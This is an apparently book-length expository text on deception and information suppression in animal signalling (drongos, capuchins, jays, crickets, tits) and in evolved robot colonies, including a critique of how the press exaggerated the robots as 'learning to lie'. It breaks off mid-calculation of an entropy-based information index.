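A listener that judges each type of call separately can be fooled by a sender that uses many types. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a babbler hears two true alarms of each of 17 types in a season, and that a drongo gives it 340 false ones. If the drongo always uses the same type, only 2 of the 342 calls of that type are true, or 0.6 per cent, and the babbler should ignore them. If the drongo spreads its false alarms evenly across the 17 types, each type has 2 true calls and 20 false ones. About 9 per cent are true, far above the 1 per cent threshold,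 so the babbler should flee when it hears any of them.

Drongos can partly escape frequency dependence by changing their calls, whereas a hoverfly can't change its stripes when birds begin to test them. Flower and colleagues compare this to the parasites that cause malaria and sleeping sickness, which vary their surface proteins and so evade an immune system that has learned to recognise earlier versions.

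Drongos do switch calls in the wild. Researchers saw 42 drongos make 151 repeat attempts to steal from the same target, and on average the birds changed their call about three quarters of the time. A bird choosing at random among 17 equally common calls would change even more often, so this rate means little by itself. The better evidence is that drongos were more likely to change calls after a failed attempt than after a successful one. After failures, they were also more likely to get the food if they changed the call than if they repeated it.

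Both field results barely reached statistical significance, and the second is based on 60 attempts. The drongos also chose when to switch, so the times they switched may have differed in other ways. But the playback experiment, in which the researchers chose which calls the babblers heard, supports the same explanation.

Switching calls may not work forever. Flower and colleagues point out that victims might eventually habituate to a drongo's whole repertoire. A listener that could recognise individual drongos could also learn to discount alarms from a bird that had often given false ones, whatever call it used.

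### False alarms within a group

Some animals give false alarms to members of their own group. In Iguazú National Park in Argentina, Wheeler hung wooden platforms from trees, stocked them with pieces of banana, and watched a group of 23 to 28 tufted capuchin monkeys feed. Capuchins give a "hiccup" call in response to wild cats and snakes, repeating it rapidly when the danger is high. They also give this call in other stressful situations.

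Wheeler used strict rules to decide which bursts of hiccups to treat as deceptive. He excluded a burst if the caller could have mistaken anything nearby for a predator, or if the caller fled, threatened something or suddenly watched the ground. He also excluded calls that followed another monkey's alarm or an attack on the caller. Calls that follow an attack may also be deceptive, since they often end the attack suddenly, but excluding them made the test more cautious.

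Wheeler followed one animal at a time and heard such a false alarm in 25 of 499 observation periods. Low-ranking monkeys gave 24 of them. This makes sense if the calls are a way of getting food, because dominant monkeys can push others aside. The callers were within two metres of a stocked platform in 20 of the 25 cases, although they spent only about 43 per cent of their time that close. False alarms were also more common when the bananas were on a few platforms, which dominant monkeys could easily control. Wheeler had expected more false alarms when there was less food, but found no such effect.

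At least one other monkey fled in 10 of the 25 cases, and in 7 of those the caller probably got more food as a result. Four times it climbed onto a platform that others had just left, and three times it stayed on one and kept eating while they jumped off. In the remaining three cases, at least one monkey didn't react, and the caller couldn't get onto the platform. Wheeler leaves open whether callers mean to deceive, have learned that calling brings food, or call because they are stressed.

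The listeners seem to make some allowance for these calls. Wheeler (2010), in *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchins in competitive feeding contexts*, compared how individual monkeys reacted to bursts of hiccups with no visible cause. Away from contested food, they fled from 12 of 44 bursts, or 27 per cent. At the platforms, they fled from 8 of 105, or under 8 per cent. (More than a third of the false alarms in the earlier study caused a flight, but that count included a flight by any monkey near the caller.)

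The monkeys looked around without fleeing about as often at the platforms (after 22 per cent of bursts) as away from contested food (25 per cent). A monkey that only looks up keeps its place at the food, so looking is worthwhile even when a real predator is too unlikely to justify running.

Monkeys beside a platform fled most often, from 4 of 17 calls, compared with 2 of 30 for monkeys on a platform and 2 of 54 for those farther away. This didn't fit Wheeler's prediction that monkeys on or beside a platform would ignore alarms more often than those farther away, because they had more food to lose. He suggests that distance from the caller may explain the result. Capuchins at Iguazú usually detect cats and snakes at very short range, so a monkey close to the caller is in more danger if the alarm is true.

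Capuchin monkeys appear to judge which alarms to discount by the situation rather than the sound. In *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) compared false alarms with calls that monkeys gave at model ocelots and snakes, and found almost no difference in acoustic structure. They also played both kinds to capuchins away from contested food. The monkeys reacted to both at the same rate and, if anything, were more inclined to flee from the false ones.

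That still doesn't show that capuchins have adapted to deception. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt note that monkeys competing for food may ignore signals of every kind. Settling this would require testing whether capuchins competing for food also discount calls that are never used deceptively.

Golden snub-nosed monkeys in China provide many more calls but weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues, whose three criteria for functional deception appear above, filmed a band at a feeding site over 200 sessions. They analysed 7,772 alarm calls and classed 3,915 as presumed deceptive. Another 3,494 were responses to other alarms, 142 followed aggression, and only 221 were caused by a potential threat.

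If the classification is right, there were about 18 false alarms for every alarm with a plausible cause, so roughly 5 per cent of alarms would be true. That is still enough to make fleeing worthwhile under the illustrative values above. The presumed false alarms were most frequent in winter, in bad weather and early in a feeding session, when the monkeys were probably hungriest. Females gave them more often than males.

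But Wang and colleagues identified these calls largely by ruling out other causes. Half of all calls had no visible cause, so the call may instead be a general alert or distress call, as they acknowledge. Either kind of call would also become more frequent as competition increased. The researchers didn't play the calls back to the monkeys, and their acoustic comparison was too limited to show that the supposed false alarms were the same as true ones. They add that observers were more likely to miss calls made outside the feeding site.

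The snub-nosed monkeys also responded differently from the capuchins. They reacted more often when competition was high, and they were no less likely to react to females' calls, which were presumably less reliable. They were more likely to flee when more time had passed since the last presumed false alarm, which looks like habituation. The capuchin study is smaller, but its stricter rules and the later playbacks make it much stronger evidence that primates use false alarms to get food.

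### Judging the caller

Siberian jays use their history with a caller to decide how to respond. They live in small groups that defend large territories, where they store food for the winter. Jays from neighbouring territories sometimes intrude and give the call for a perched hawk when there is no hawk, which can drive the owners away from food. Members of the same group depend on the same stores, so they have less to gain by deceiving one another.

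For *Who do you trust?* (2021), Cunha and Griesser played false alarm calls to breeding jays feeding alone on pig fat in northern Sweden. In one experiment, each of the 12 birds tested had shared a group with another of the 12 two to five years earlier. When a jay heard its former companion's call, it left the food after an average of 0.3 seconds and stayed away for about seven minutes. When it heard the call of a jay whose home was at least six kilometres away, it took an average of 9.2 seconds to leave and returned after about three minutes.

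That difference might reflect familiarity alone. In a second experiment, Cunha and Griesser used 28 pairs of neighbours, which meet about once a day but had never lived in the same group. The jays took 20.1 seconds to leave on hearing a neighbour and 15.2 seconds on hearing a stranger, a difference that was not statistically significant, so familiarity alone is evidently not enough to explain the earlier result. Among former companions, neither kinship nor time spent living together had a detectable effect, though with only 12 birds a modest effect would be easy to miss.

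Cunha and Griesser describe the jays as ignoring neighbours, but this seems a little strong. The jays may only have given the calls less weight. Those that heard a neighbour or a stranger still left the food sooner than undisturbed jays, which stayed for 45 seconds on average. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers observed the undisturbed jays two or three years later and without playing any sound.

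It would be reasonable for jays to discount alarm calls to some degree. The researchers observed false calls about every fifth day but a perched hawk only about once every eight and a half months, or about 50 false calls for each hawk. At those odds, a jay should still flee if a missed hawk harms it 100 times as much as a needless flight, as in the illustrative numbers, but should stay if the harm is only 20 times as much. These figures alone don't show whether the jays' response is the best one, but a jay that separates callers into groups can keep fleeing when reliable companions call without fleeing at every intruder's false alarm.

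It is unclear how jays make the distinction. They might remember individual voices, or they might respond to calls that resemble their own, since former group members sound more alike than neighbours or strangers do. In an earlier experiment, however, breeders feeding with young birds left at once even when a stranger gave the call. Cunha and Griesser think that adults respond to every hawk call in front of juveniles because the juveniles have to learn what it means. If so, families with young remain easy to deceive, which may be why neighbours still give false calls.

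### Why babblers put up with drongos

The threshold explains why a babbler flees when it hears an alarm, but not why it accepts a known thief's company. Babblers accept drongos partly because drongos give true alarms and mob birds of prey. Drongos also warn of ground predators more often when they are with babblers than when alone, although these predators rarely threaten drongos themselves.

A drongo waiting to steal also makes a quiet "twank" every four or five seconds, even though this reveals its presence. In *Singing for your supper*, Radford, Bell and colleagues compared how 27 babblers behaved in the two minutes before and after a drongo began to keep watch above them. With a drongo on watch, the babblers looked up less often and caught more prey. Their groups also spread out more and fed more in the open.

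To check that the call itself had this effect, the researchers played eight babbler groups five minutes of twanks, and five minutes of background noise on another day. The twanks produced the same changes, and the babblers caught more food per minute. A babbler that listens for a drongo doesn't have to keep stopping to look for danger, and those stops may give its prey time to escape into the sand.

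The babblers responded less strongly to drongos than to babblers that kept watch. Radford and colleagues suggest that the babblers may still be guarding against theft, or that drongos are less reliable lookouts because they spend much of their time watching for food to steal. Babblers also spend less time with any one drongo than with their own group, so they have fewer chances to learn how reliable that drongo is.

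The twank probably benefits drongos too, because babblers that find more food in the open provide more to steal. Radford and colleagues think the call may have originated as a way of exploiting babblers. If so, a call that began as exploitation also helps babblers eat more, which would weaken selection on them to avoid drongos.

Drongos also follow sociable weavers, another bird. In *Interspecific signalling between mutualists*, Baigrie, Thompson and Flower (2014) found that drongos give a sentinel call after a false alarm has made the weavers flee. The weavers then resume feeding sooner, so they lose less feeding time to the false alarm. In the earlier calculation, an "all clear" that halves the loss from a needless flight from 5 to 2.5 also roughly halves the threshold, so that fleeing is worthwhile when only 0.5 per cent of alarms are true.

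Baigrie (2013), in *Mutualism benefits and the evolution of an interspecific sentry call*, found that weavers were no more likely to flee from later false alarms when drongos had given the all-clear call. Weavers do approach the call, and the drongo seems to benefit from attracting them and perhaps from having more chances to steal.

Radford and colleagues didn't have the data to tell whether babblers gain more from drongos than they lose to them. The balance probably varies with group size, since a drongo's watchfulness is worth less to a large group than to a small one.

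## How did evolving robots come to signal away from food?

Biologists cannot observe how a deceptive call such as the drongo's false alarm first evolved, because signals leave no fossils and both the call and the response to it already have a long history by the time anyone studies them. Evolutionary robotics lets researchers watch the process from the start. They give each robot in a population a string of numbers, its genome, which determines how it reacts to what its sensors detect. They then score every robot on a task, copy the genomes of the best ones with small random changes, and repeat this for many generations.

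The method can produce behaviour that nobody specified. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes round robots with six distance sensors on one side and two on the other. The researchers selected them for moving efficiently through a maze, and the score didn't depend on which side was in front. But the best robots in every population drove with the six sensors forward, because robots that drove the other way were more likely to hit corners and so left fewer copies.

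In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) applied the method to signalling. Their robots earned points only by staying near food, and each had a light that other robots could see.

### Food and poison that look alike

Each trial began with ten robots at random positions in a square arena, three metres on each side. A food source and a poison source, each 10 centimetres in radius, stood near opposite corners. Both gave off red light that was visible throughout the arena, so a robot couldn't tell which was which from a distance. A disc of grey paper, 25 centimetres in radius, lay under the food and a black one under the poison. A robot could detect the difference with sensors on its underside, but only when it was on the paper.

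Each robot drove on two tracks and had a camera that covered all directions. A ring around its body could light up blue without any penalty to the robot.

A trial lasted one minute, divided into 1,200 steps of 50 milliseconds. A robot gained a point for each step in which it detected food and lost a point for each step in which it detected poison. Its performance was the total over ten trials. A robot neither gained nor lost points for using its light.

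Only eight of the ten robots could feed at the same time, and robots at the food sometimes pushed one another away. A robot that attracted others to the food therefore helped them find it but risked losing its own place.

### How thirty numbers control a robot

A small neural network connected each robot's sensors to its tracks and light. One of its ten inputs registered food and another registered poison. Each jumped to 1 when the robot detected the corresponding paper, then faded by 5 per cent per step after the robot left, which gave the robot a memory of about a second. The other eight inputs measured the amounts of red and blue in each quarter of the camera's view.

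The three outputs controlled the left track, the right track and the light. Every input had a direct connection to every output, which makes 30 connections, each with a weight between −1 and 1. The network calculated each output as

tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀),

where the x's are the inputs and the w's are their weights for that output. The tanh function squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1 without changing its sign. For the tracks, the sign set the direction and the size set the speed. The light was on whenever its output was above zero.

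A few of these weights are enough to make a robot shine its light away from the food. In an invented example, the four red inputs each have a weight of 0.5 for the light, the food input has a weight of −1, and the rest have a weight of zero. Away from the food, any red light makes the sum positive, so the robot shines. At the food, the food input subtracts 1, and the robot goes dark unless the red inputs add up to more than 2. The robot only reacts to red light and grey paper, with no representation of what others will believe when they see its light.

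Two descriptions of the experiment differ in details that anyone rebuilding it would need. Mitri's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), reports the same results but gives the network an eleventh input, constantly set to −1, so that a robot could act even when it sensed nothing. That makes 33 weights instead of 30. The thesis also gives the probability of mixing genomes as 0.2 instead of 0.05. At least one description is presumably mistaken on these points.

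### One generation, step by step

The population consisted of 1,000 robots in 100 colonies of ten. The genomes in the first generation were random, so the robots had no tendency to approach food or to use their lights in any particular way. According to the 2007 article, each generation then went through the following steps:

1. Every colony completed its ten trials, and the program added up each robot's points.
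2. The program selected 200 robots as parents, by one of two rules explained below.
3. It paired parents at random. With a probability of 0.05, the two genomes swapped everything beyond a randomly chosen point, which is called crossover. The program kept one of the two resulting genomes.
4. Each weight took up 8 bits of the genome, so a genome had 240 bits. Each bit had a 1 per cent chance of flipping, which works out at 2.4 mutations per new genome on average.
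5. The new genomes went into 100 new colonies, and the cycle began again.

The researchers evolved the robots for 500 generations. They repeated the whole experiment 20 times for each treatment, starting each repetition, or replicate, from new random genomes.

### Who was related, and who got copied

The four treatments combined two ways of forming colonies with two ways of choosing parents. In related colonies, all ten robots had the same genome (relatedness 1). In unrelated colonies, the program made 1,000 separate genomes and distributed them at random (relatedness 0). Under individual-level selection, the 200 robots with the highest scores in the whole population became parents. Under colony-level selection, every robot from the 20 colonies with the highest average scores became a parent, regardless of its own score.

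These differences affect how a robot's genome benefits when the robot helps another. If the other robot is a clone, its points help copies of the genome spread. Under colony-level selection, its points raise the colony's average score, which both robots' chances of selection depend on. But if the robots are unrelated and selection is individual, they only compete, for space at the food and for a place among the 200 parents.

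As a control, the researchers also ran every treatment with the blue lights disabled. Robots in all four controls evolved to find the food and stay near it, and more than half reached it within 30 seconds. Of the four controls, clones under colony-level selection scored highest and unrelated robots under colony-level selection scored lowest. Floreano and colleagues attribute this to differences in how efficiently selection worked. A fair test of signalling therefore compares each treatment with its own control.

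| Colony | Robots copied | Signals that evolved | Score compared with disabled lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clones | All robots in the best 20 colonies | Light at food or at poison | Higher |
| Ten clones | The best 200 robots | Light at food or at poison | Higher |
| Ten unrelated robots | All robots in the best 20 colonies | Light at food or at poison | Higher |
| Ten unrelated robots | The best 200 robots | Light away from food | Lower |

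### Two honest systems, and why the worse one lasted

Among clones under colony-level selection, robots in 12 of the 20 replicates evolved to light up mainly near the food. In the other eight, they tended to light up near the poison. Robots moved towards the blue light in all 12 replicates with food signals, and away from it in seven of the eight with poison signals.

Both systems helped robots find food, but signalling food worked better. Colonies that signalled food averaged 259.6, compared with 197.0 for those that signalled poison. These scores are hard to interpret on their own, because ten trials of 1,200 steps should allow a total of up to 12,000. Mitri's thesis gives the same results as 0.43 and 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1. A robot would score 0.43 if it spent 43 per cent of its time at the food and none at the poison.

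Floreano and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, a robot at the food can keep signalling while it feeds, whereas a robot at the poison loses points as long as it stays there to signal. Second, blue light around the food remains visible when a crowd of feeding robots hides the red light.

Selection still didn't replace the poison signal with the better one, and no replicate in this treatment switched systems over the last 200 generations. Suppose that clones signal at the poison and move away from blue light. If a mutation makes them light up at the food instead, they drive one another away from it. If a mutation makes them approach blue light while they still signal at the poison, they gather there and lose points. They would benefit only if the signal and the response changed together, but as with the hoverflies' stripes, each step has to help immediately.

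Four replicates in the other two treatments with honest signals did switch from signalling poison to signalling food, three of them clones under individual-level selection and one unrelated robots under colony-level selection. Robots in these treatments lit up only 18.3 and 24.0 per cent of the time they detected poison, compared with 82.3 per cent among clones under colony-level selection. A population that makes little use of a signal loses little when the signal breaks down, so it can switch more easily.

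### Lights in the wrong place

Unrelated robots under individual-level selection instead evolved a tendency to light up when far from the food, in all 20 replicates. Receivers still tended to approach the light in 17 of the 20, although one might expect them to evolve to ignore or avoid it. If attraction and avoidance were equally likely, 17 or more replicates would show attraction in only about one in 800 such experiments. The colonies also did worse than control colonies with disabled lights, by 4.7 per cent according to Mitri's thesis.

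According to the thesis, the team measured the tendency to signal as the share of time that robots were lit while near the food minus the share of time that they were lit while near the poison. To measure the response, they placed a robot 35 centimetres from a stationary, lit robot, in each of two directions. They counted an approach only if the robot was closer half a second later in both cases.

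Robots kept approaching blue light even though it tended to appear away from food. Floreano and colleagues propose that this response evolved because the light was at first an accidental cue to where the food was. Early robots lit up at random, but as they became better at finding food, more of them gathered there, so there was more blue light near it. Selection then favoured robots that approached the light. Once robots responded in this way, one that lit up elsewhere could draw competitors away from the food.

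The first half of this explanation has experimental support. When the researchers forced robots to light up at random, the robots evolved to approach blue light. The 2007 article mentions this experiment without giving the data, which appeared in Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. Attraction to blue light also declined during the last 200 generations of the 2007 experiment, as one would expect if receivers were slowly adapting to a signal that had become less useful.

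The second half is less secure because the 2007 article doesn't report whether robots that shone away from the food scored more points than robots that stayed dark there. The benefit isn't obvious, since a robot that lights up in an empty part of the arena isn't feeding at that moment. If it lures a competitor away, the robots already at the food benefit first. The sender could benefit later by finding more space when it reaches the food, and because lighting up carries no penalty, even a small benefit might be enough. But the light could also persist away from the food because it does the sender no harm there.

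The measure of signalling can't settle the matter either, because it is negative both when robots light up often near the poison and when they have merely stopped lighting up near the food. The first would suggest falsification and the second information suppression. After studying the same treatment more closely, Mitri concluded in her thesis that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information by suppressing their signals. The false food signal is therefore one interpretation of the 2007 results, and Mitri, who worked on that study, later revised it.

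It is also unclear whether misleading lights caused the whole loss in performance. In her later analysis, Mitri found that 2.3 per cent of robots had extreme responses to blue light and scored 0.01 on average, compared with 0.29 for robots with the most successful response. She attributes the colonies' lower performance to the robots with extreme responses. But raising their scores to 0.29 would increase the overall average by only about 0.006, or roughly 2 per cent, which is about half of the 4.7 per cent difference, so something else probably contributed.

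### What happened on real robots

All the evolution took place in a computer simulation that modelled how the real robots move. Evolving physical robots would have been impractical. In one replicate, each of 100 colonies completed ten one-minute trials per generation for 500 generations, which would take 347 days of nonstop trials in a single arena. The 80 replicates with working lights would take about 76 years, and the controls would take longer still.

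Finally, the researchers loaded an evolved genome into physical robots and report that the robots behaved like the simulated ones. They refer readers to a film of this but give no scores for the physical robots. Their photograph shows robots shining around the food, as in the honest system, and they don't say whether they also tested a colony from the deceptive treatment.

A successful transfer suggests that the simulation represented the robots accurately, but it doesn't make the arena a good model of nature. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* points out that robot experiments usually use simple, unchanging arenas, whereas most animals evolve in complex environments that vary with time of day and season. The 2007 robots had one food source, always in the same kind of place, and they couldn't recognise individual senders, which Siberian jays may do.

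### How the story changed in the retelling

Robots in the deceptive treatment tended to shine away from the food and approach one another's lights. Popular accounts often go further and describe the robots as planning to lie. In Abrams's *Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, in Discover magazine, "cheater" robots tell others that the poison is food and then go off to eat, while heroic robots die to warn their companions. But the 2007 paper doesn't describe robots luring others to the poison and then leaving to feed, and no robot died during a trial, because poison only took away points. Floreano may have encouraged the confusion, since Abrams quotes him as saying that robots that eat poison die.

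In the colonies where misleading signals evolved, all ten robots were unrelated, so there was no clan to protect from outsiders. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) wrongly reports that the researchers introduced outsiders with different genomes, and that clan members flashed their lights far from the food to draw them away.

The 2009 study added to the confusion. It used only unrelated robots under individual-level selection, and its main finding was that they came to shine less near the food. Yong (2009) described the study accurately, but under the headline *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, almost the same as Technology Review's headline for the earlier study. One reader of Slashdot's *Neural Networks-Equipped Robots Evolve the Ability To Deceive*, which covered the 2009 results, objected that the robots were concealing food, not deceiving anyone. Another comment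 claimed that the robots signalled that poison was food and watched the others die, and a third called the results old news and linked to a 2008 story.

Popular Science (2009) made a different mistake about the second study. It claimed that the researchers designed the robots to cooperate and programmed the first generation to light up at food, and that later generations "learned to lie." In fact, the first genomes were random, and the selection rule rewarded individual success. Mitri's own summary, *The evolution of communication in robots*, distinguishes the two studies. It cites the 2007 article for the reliable signals that evolved despite competition, and the 2009 article for the suppression of cues.

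### When honest populations meet

Later work from Lausanne varied relatedness in smaller steps and examined more closely how signalling systems become fixed. In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012) asked whether identical conditions would always produce the same signals. They simulated groups of 20 clones searching for a single food source, with no poison. A robot could detect the food only when on top of it. Robots could shine either blue or green, so they could evolve two separate signals.

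After 1,000 generations, robots in all 20 populations used one of the colours at the food. In 11 populations, that was the only signal. In the other nine, robots also used the second colour away from the food, apparently to indicate that there was none there. A light away from the food can therefore be an honest signal, and whether it misleads depends on how receivers respond to it.

Robots in populations with one signal performed better, spending 19.6 per cent of their time on the food, compared with 16.8 per cent in populations with two. The two types of population began to diverge within the first ten generations, depending on which mutations happened to come first and spread. To check that the second colour mattered, the researchers prevented robots from using it away from the food. This reduced performance in the two-signal populations in every generation after the first, but never had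 a significant effect in the one-signal populations. As with the poison signal, the less efficient system persisted because robots had come to depend on it.

The researchers then mixed the populations, which is close to what Technology Review had wrongly described five years earlier. They put ten robots from one population in an arena with ten from another, and ran 760,000 tests to cover every pair of populations. Competition reduced the performance of one-signal populations by 43.6 per cent on average, but that of two-signal populations by only 16.1 per cent. This reversed the ranking, with two-signal robots now spending 14 per cent of their time on the food and one-signal robots 11.1 per cent, although selection had never favoured either type for its ability to compete with robots from other populations.

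Wischmann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and robustness, but they don't identify which interactions caused it. Robots may have misread the colours used by other populations. If blue means "food" in one population and "no food here" in another, robots from the first would approach the blue lights of the second and find nothing. The second population might benefit, but this wouldn't be functional deception, because the signal evolved before the two populations met and so didn't persist by misleading anyone.

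## When does selection favour hiding information?

Signals and cues often reach receivers whose response harms the sender. A male cricket's song attracts females, but in Hawaii it also attracts a fly whose larvae eat him from the inside. A bird that calls at a feeder gains companions that help it watch for hawks but may also steal the seeds it stores.

Suppose that a sender gains B when it makes itself noticeable to helpful receivers. An unwanted receiver responds with probability r, and does harm C if it responds. Giving less away is the better strategy when

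rC > B.

The probability r can change. If senders hide so well that receivers learn little from them, receivers may stop responding, which would weaken selection for hiding.

### Crickets that stopped singing

Male Pacific field crickets sing by rubbing their wings together, and the song is a signal that females use to find them. The parasitic fly *Ormia ochracea*, a North American species that biologists first recorded in Hawaii in 1989, uses the same song as a cue. A female fly follows it to the cricket and deposits larvae that burrow into him and usually kill him within about ten days.

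The biologist Marlene Zuk and her colleagues found in the 1990s that flies had parasitised a third of the crickets on the island of Kauai. In 2001 she heard only one male calling there. In 2003 she heard none, but Milius reports in *Science News* that Zuk saw more crickets by headlamp than there had been for years. Zuk, Rotenberry and Tinghitella (2006), in *Silent night*, reported that more than 90 per cent of the males were now of a silent form.

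These "flatwing" males have wings like a female's, without the structures that produce sound. *Rapid parallel adaptation despite gene flow in silent crickets* traces the change to a single location on the X chromosome and reports that the share of flatwing males rose from 0 to over 95 per cent in about 20 to 30 generations. *Field cricket genome reveals the footprint of recent, abrupt adaptation* estimates that this took fewer than 20 generations, with three or four generations a year.

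Either figure implies very strong selection. If one male in a hundred was silent at the start and nine in ten were silent 20 generations later, the ratio of silent to singing males grew by about 40 per cent per generation. In the earlier example of the banded flies, the equivalent ratio grew by 10 per cent. The advantage of silence to a male was probably even larger, because the mutation is on the X chromosome and about two thirds of all X chromosomes are in females, which don't sing.

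In *Genomic signatures of adaptation across a landscape of crickets*, Rayner, Yusuf and colleagues (2026) measured the danger of singing in 489 ten-minute trials at 11 sites on three Hawaiian islands. Traps that played cricket song caught 415 flies, while an equal number of silent traps caught one. Earlier dissections had found fly larvae in more than 30 per cent of males that could sing and in fewer than 1 per cent of flatwing males.

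But a silent male also has trouble attracting females. To compare the two effects, Rayner and colleagues assumed that a male sings for 7.6 minutes a night during the hours when flies are most active. A visit from a fly is fatal 61 per cent of the time, and an infested male can reproduce for six more days. If F is the average number of flies that ten minutes of song attract, a singing male's nightly chance of a fatal infestation is

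P = 1 − 0.39^(0.76F),

and he can expect to reproduce for 1/P + 6 days, up to a maximum of 29. A silent male gets the full 29 days, but an earlier study estimated that his difficulty in attracting mates reduces his reproductive success to 0.609 of a singer's.

If one playback in four attracts a fly, F is 0.25, P is about 16 per cent, and the singer has about 12 days. The silent male has 2.4 times as long. Multiplying 2.4 by 0.609 gives about 1.46, so he is still about 46 per cent ahead. By the same formula, the two do equally well when about one playback in eight attracts a fly.

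Singing was safer at some sites. At one site on Kauai, song attracted a single fly in 36 trials, and the estimated success of silent males relative to singers was 0.609, so selection there favours singing. The estimate at another site was 2.257, which favours silence. Silence was clearly favourable at three of the 11 sites and clearly unfavourable at one. At the rest, whether silent males or singers did better changed from night to night. These estimates are rough because they use lifespans and rates of death from infestation measured in other cricket species.

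The crickets' genes provide separate evidence that the flies matter. Rayner and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 300 males and looked for variants whose frequency tracked the number of flies at each site. They found 40, 33 of them near the location associated with "curly-wing", a more recent mutation that also makes males very quiet. They found no such cluster near the flatwing location, possibly because similar flatwing forms arose from different mutations on different islands, which makes a shared pattern harder to detect.

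*Responses of intended and unintended receivers to a novel sexual signal* attributes the loss of song partly to Hawaiian females, which are much less demanding about mates than females of the same species elsewhere. Choosier females might have prevented silence from spreading by refusing to mate with silent males. *How relaxed preferences facilitate the evolution of novel animal signals* lists at least four newer forms (purring, rattling, curly-wing and small-wing) that still sing, but whose weaker songs help protect them from the fly.

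### Birds that call before eating but not before storing

A flatwing male can't sing even where there are no flies, but willow tits can decide each time whether to call. These small birds often give a loud "tää" call when they arrive at a new source of food, which attracts other birds of several species.

For *Foraging intention affects whether willow tits call*, Suzuki and Kutsukake (2017) put out feeders with sunflower seeds in a Japanese forest. They recorded 381 visits by 13 willow tits over 41 trials, noting whether each bird called before taking a seed, whether other birds were within five metres, and whether the tit ate or stored the seed. The tits typically called when they were alone and about to eat, and were usually silent when they had company or were about to store the seed.

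This fits the costs and benefits of having other birds nearby. A tit that stays near the feeder to eat is safer with others around to look out for predators. A tit storing seeds flies some distance away, where birds at the feeder give it less protection and a bird that follows it may steal the store. Willow tits also ranked below the other three species that used the feeders (nuthatches, varied tits and Japanese tits), so they would have struggled to defend food.

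Suzuki and Kutsukake played the calls at ten sites and background noise at ten others. More birds approached the calls in the first 90 seconds, and they stayed longer, so a tit that keeps quiet attracts fewer birds. However, the experiment didn't test whether silence saves stored seeds. Tits might be quiet while storing food only because company is less useful then, or because a loud call could attract a predator. The order of visits might also help explain the link between silence and storing, since tits called less and stored more seeds after their first visit to a feeder, although the statistical analysis allowed for the number of visits.

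*Diurnal variation in the production of vocal information about food* reports that wild tits called most often in the morning and less often in the early afternoon, while groups at the feeders continued to grow. A bird that already has plenty of company gains little by attracting more.

An animal may stay quiet around food for reasons unrelated to other members of its group. In *Cognitive Components of Vocal Communication*, captive pygmy marmosets called less when they were given live mealworms, although mealworms were among their favourite foods. In an earlier field study, white-faced capuchins gave more than four times as many calls while foraging for fruit as while foraging for insects. The monkeys probably call less around live prey because it may escape if it notices them. Researchers therefore have to rule out this explanation before concluding that a quiet animal is hiding food from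 its companions.

### Do rhesus monkeys punish silence?

If companions discover that an animal found food and kept quiet, they might punish it. *Costs of deception* (Hauser, 1992) reported evidence of this in free-ranging rhesus monkeys. Hauser argued that withholding information should be more common than falsifying it, because withholding is harder to detect. A false alarm draws attention to the caller, but companions that see a silent monkey with food may not know whether it is hiding the find or has not called yet.

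In Hauser's field experiments, monkeys that found food called in 45 per cent of trials. Group members were more aggressive towards silent finders they caught with food than towards finders that had called, and silent females ate less than females that called. If these findings are right, group members can make silence less beneficial by attacking the silent finders they catch.

The study's standing is uncertain because its author was later found to have committed scientific misconduct. According to Harvard Magazine's *Research misconduct by former Harvard professor Marc Hauser reported* (2012), a 2010 internal investigation found Hauser "solely responsible" for eight instances of misconduct, and he resigned the following year. Retraction Watch's *Former Harvard psychology prof Marc Hauser committed misconduct in four NIH grants* (2012) reports federal findings that include fabricated data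 in a 2002 paper on tamarins and false statements about the results and methods of a 2007 paper on rhesus monkeys. Hauser neither admitted nor denied misconduct.

The 1992 paper isn't among the itemised findings, but its absence doesn't mean anyone checked its data. *Food-associated calls in rhesus macaques* (1993) gives the same figure of 45 per cent and adds that the monkeys did not call in control trials with sticks. Hauser was also an author of that paper, so it isn't an independent replication.

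Even if the data are sound, the monkeys chose whether to call, so those that kept quiet may have differed in other ways. For instance, they may have been attacked more often in general. The claim that rhesus monkeys punish silence is plausible, but other researchers need to run a new test of it.

### How random light became informative

Field studies can compare silent and signalling animals, but they rarely show how hiding begins. In a 2009 robot experiment, Mitri and colleagues recorded this process from the first generation. They used the arena from the 2007 study but ran only the treatment with unrelated robots and individual-level selection, again with 20 replicates of 500 generations.

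The researchers began with the random-light experiment mentioned earlier, in which every robot lit up half the time, wherever it was. The light became informative anyway, because the robots gathered at the food. In every generation after the second, blue light was significantly more intense near the food than elsewhere in the arena.

After generation 9, the robots were significantly attracted to blue light. Their score averaged 0.2 over the rest of the experiment, which means that approaches exceeded retreats by 20 percentage points in tests with a stationary lit robot.

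The light was therefore a cue, like a mouse's rustling. Unlike the mouse, though, a robot could have switched its light off without changing how it moved, if the researchers had allowed it to. Doing so could have helped the robot keep its place at the food, because the light could attract a crowd that would displace it.

### Measuring the information in the light

To track how much the light revealed, Mitri and colleagues used an index based on Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, called entropy. A robot's camera view has four quarters. At each time step until the robot reached the food, the researchers ranked the quarters from most to least blue light and noted the rank of the quarter that contained the food. This gives four proportions, p₁ to p₄. The entropy is

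H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄).

If the light says nothing about where the food is, all four proportions are 0.25 and H has its maximum value, Hmax = ln 4, or about 1.386. If the food is always in the brightest quarter, H is zero. The information index is the share of the maximum uncertainty that the light removes:

I = (Hmax − H) / Hmax.

Suppose that the food is in the brightest quarter 40 per cent of the time, and in the others, in order of brightness, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. The four terms are then 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, which add up to an entropy of 1.280. So

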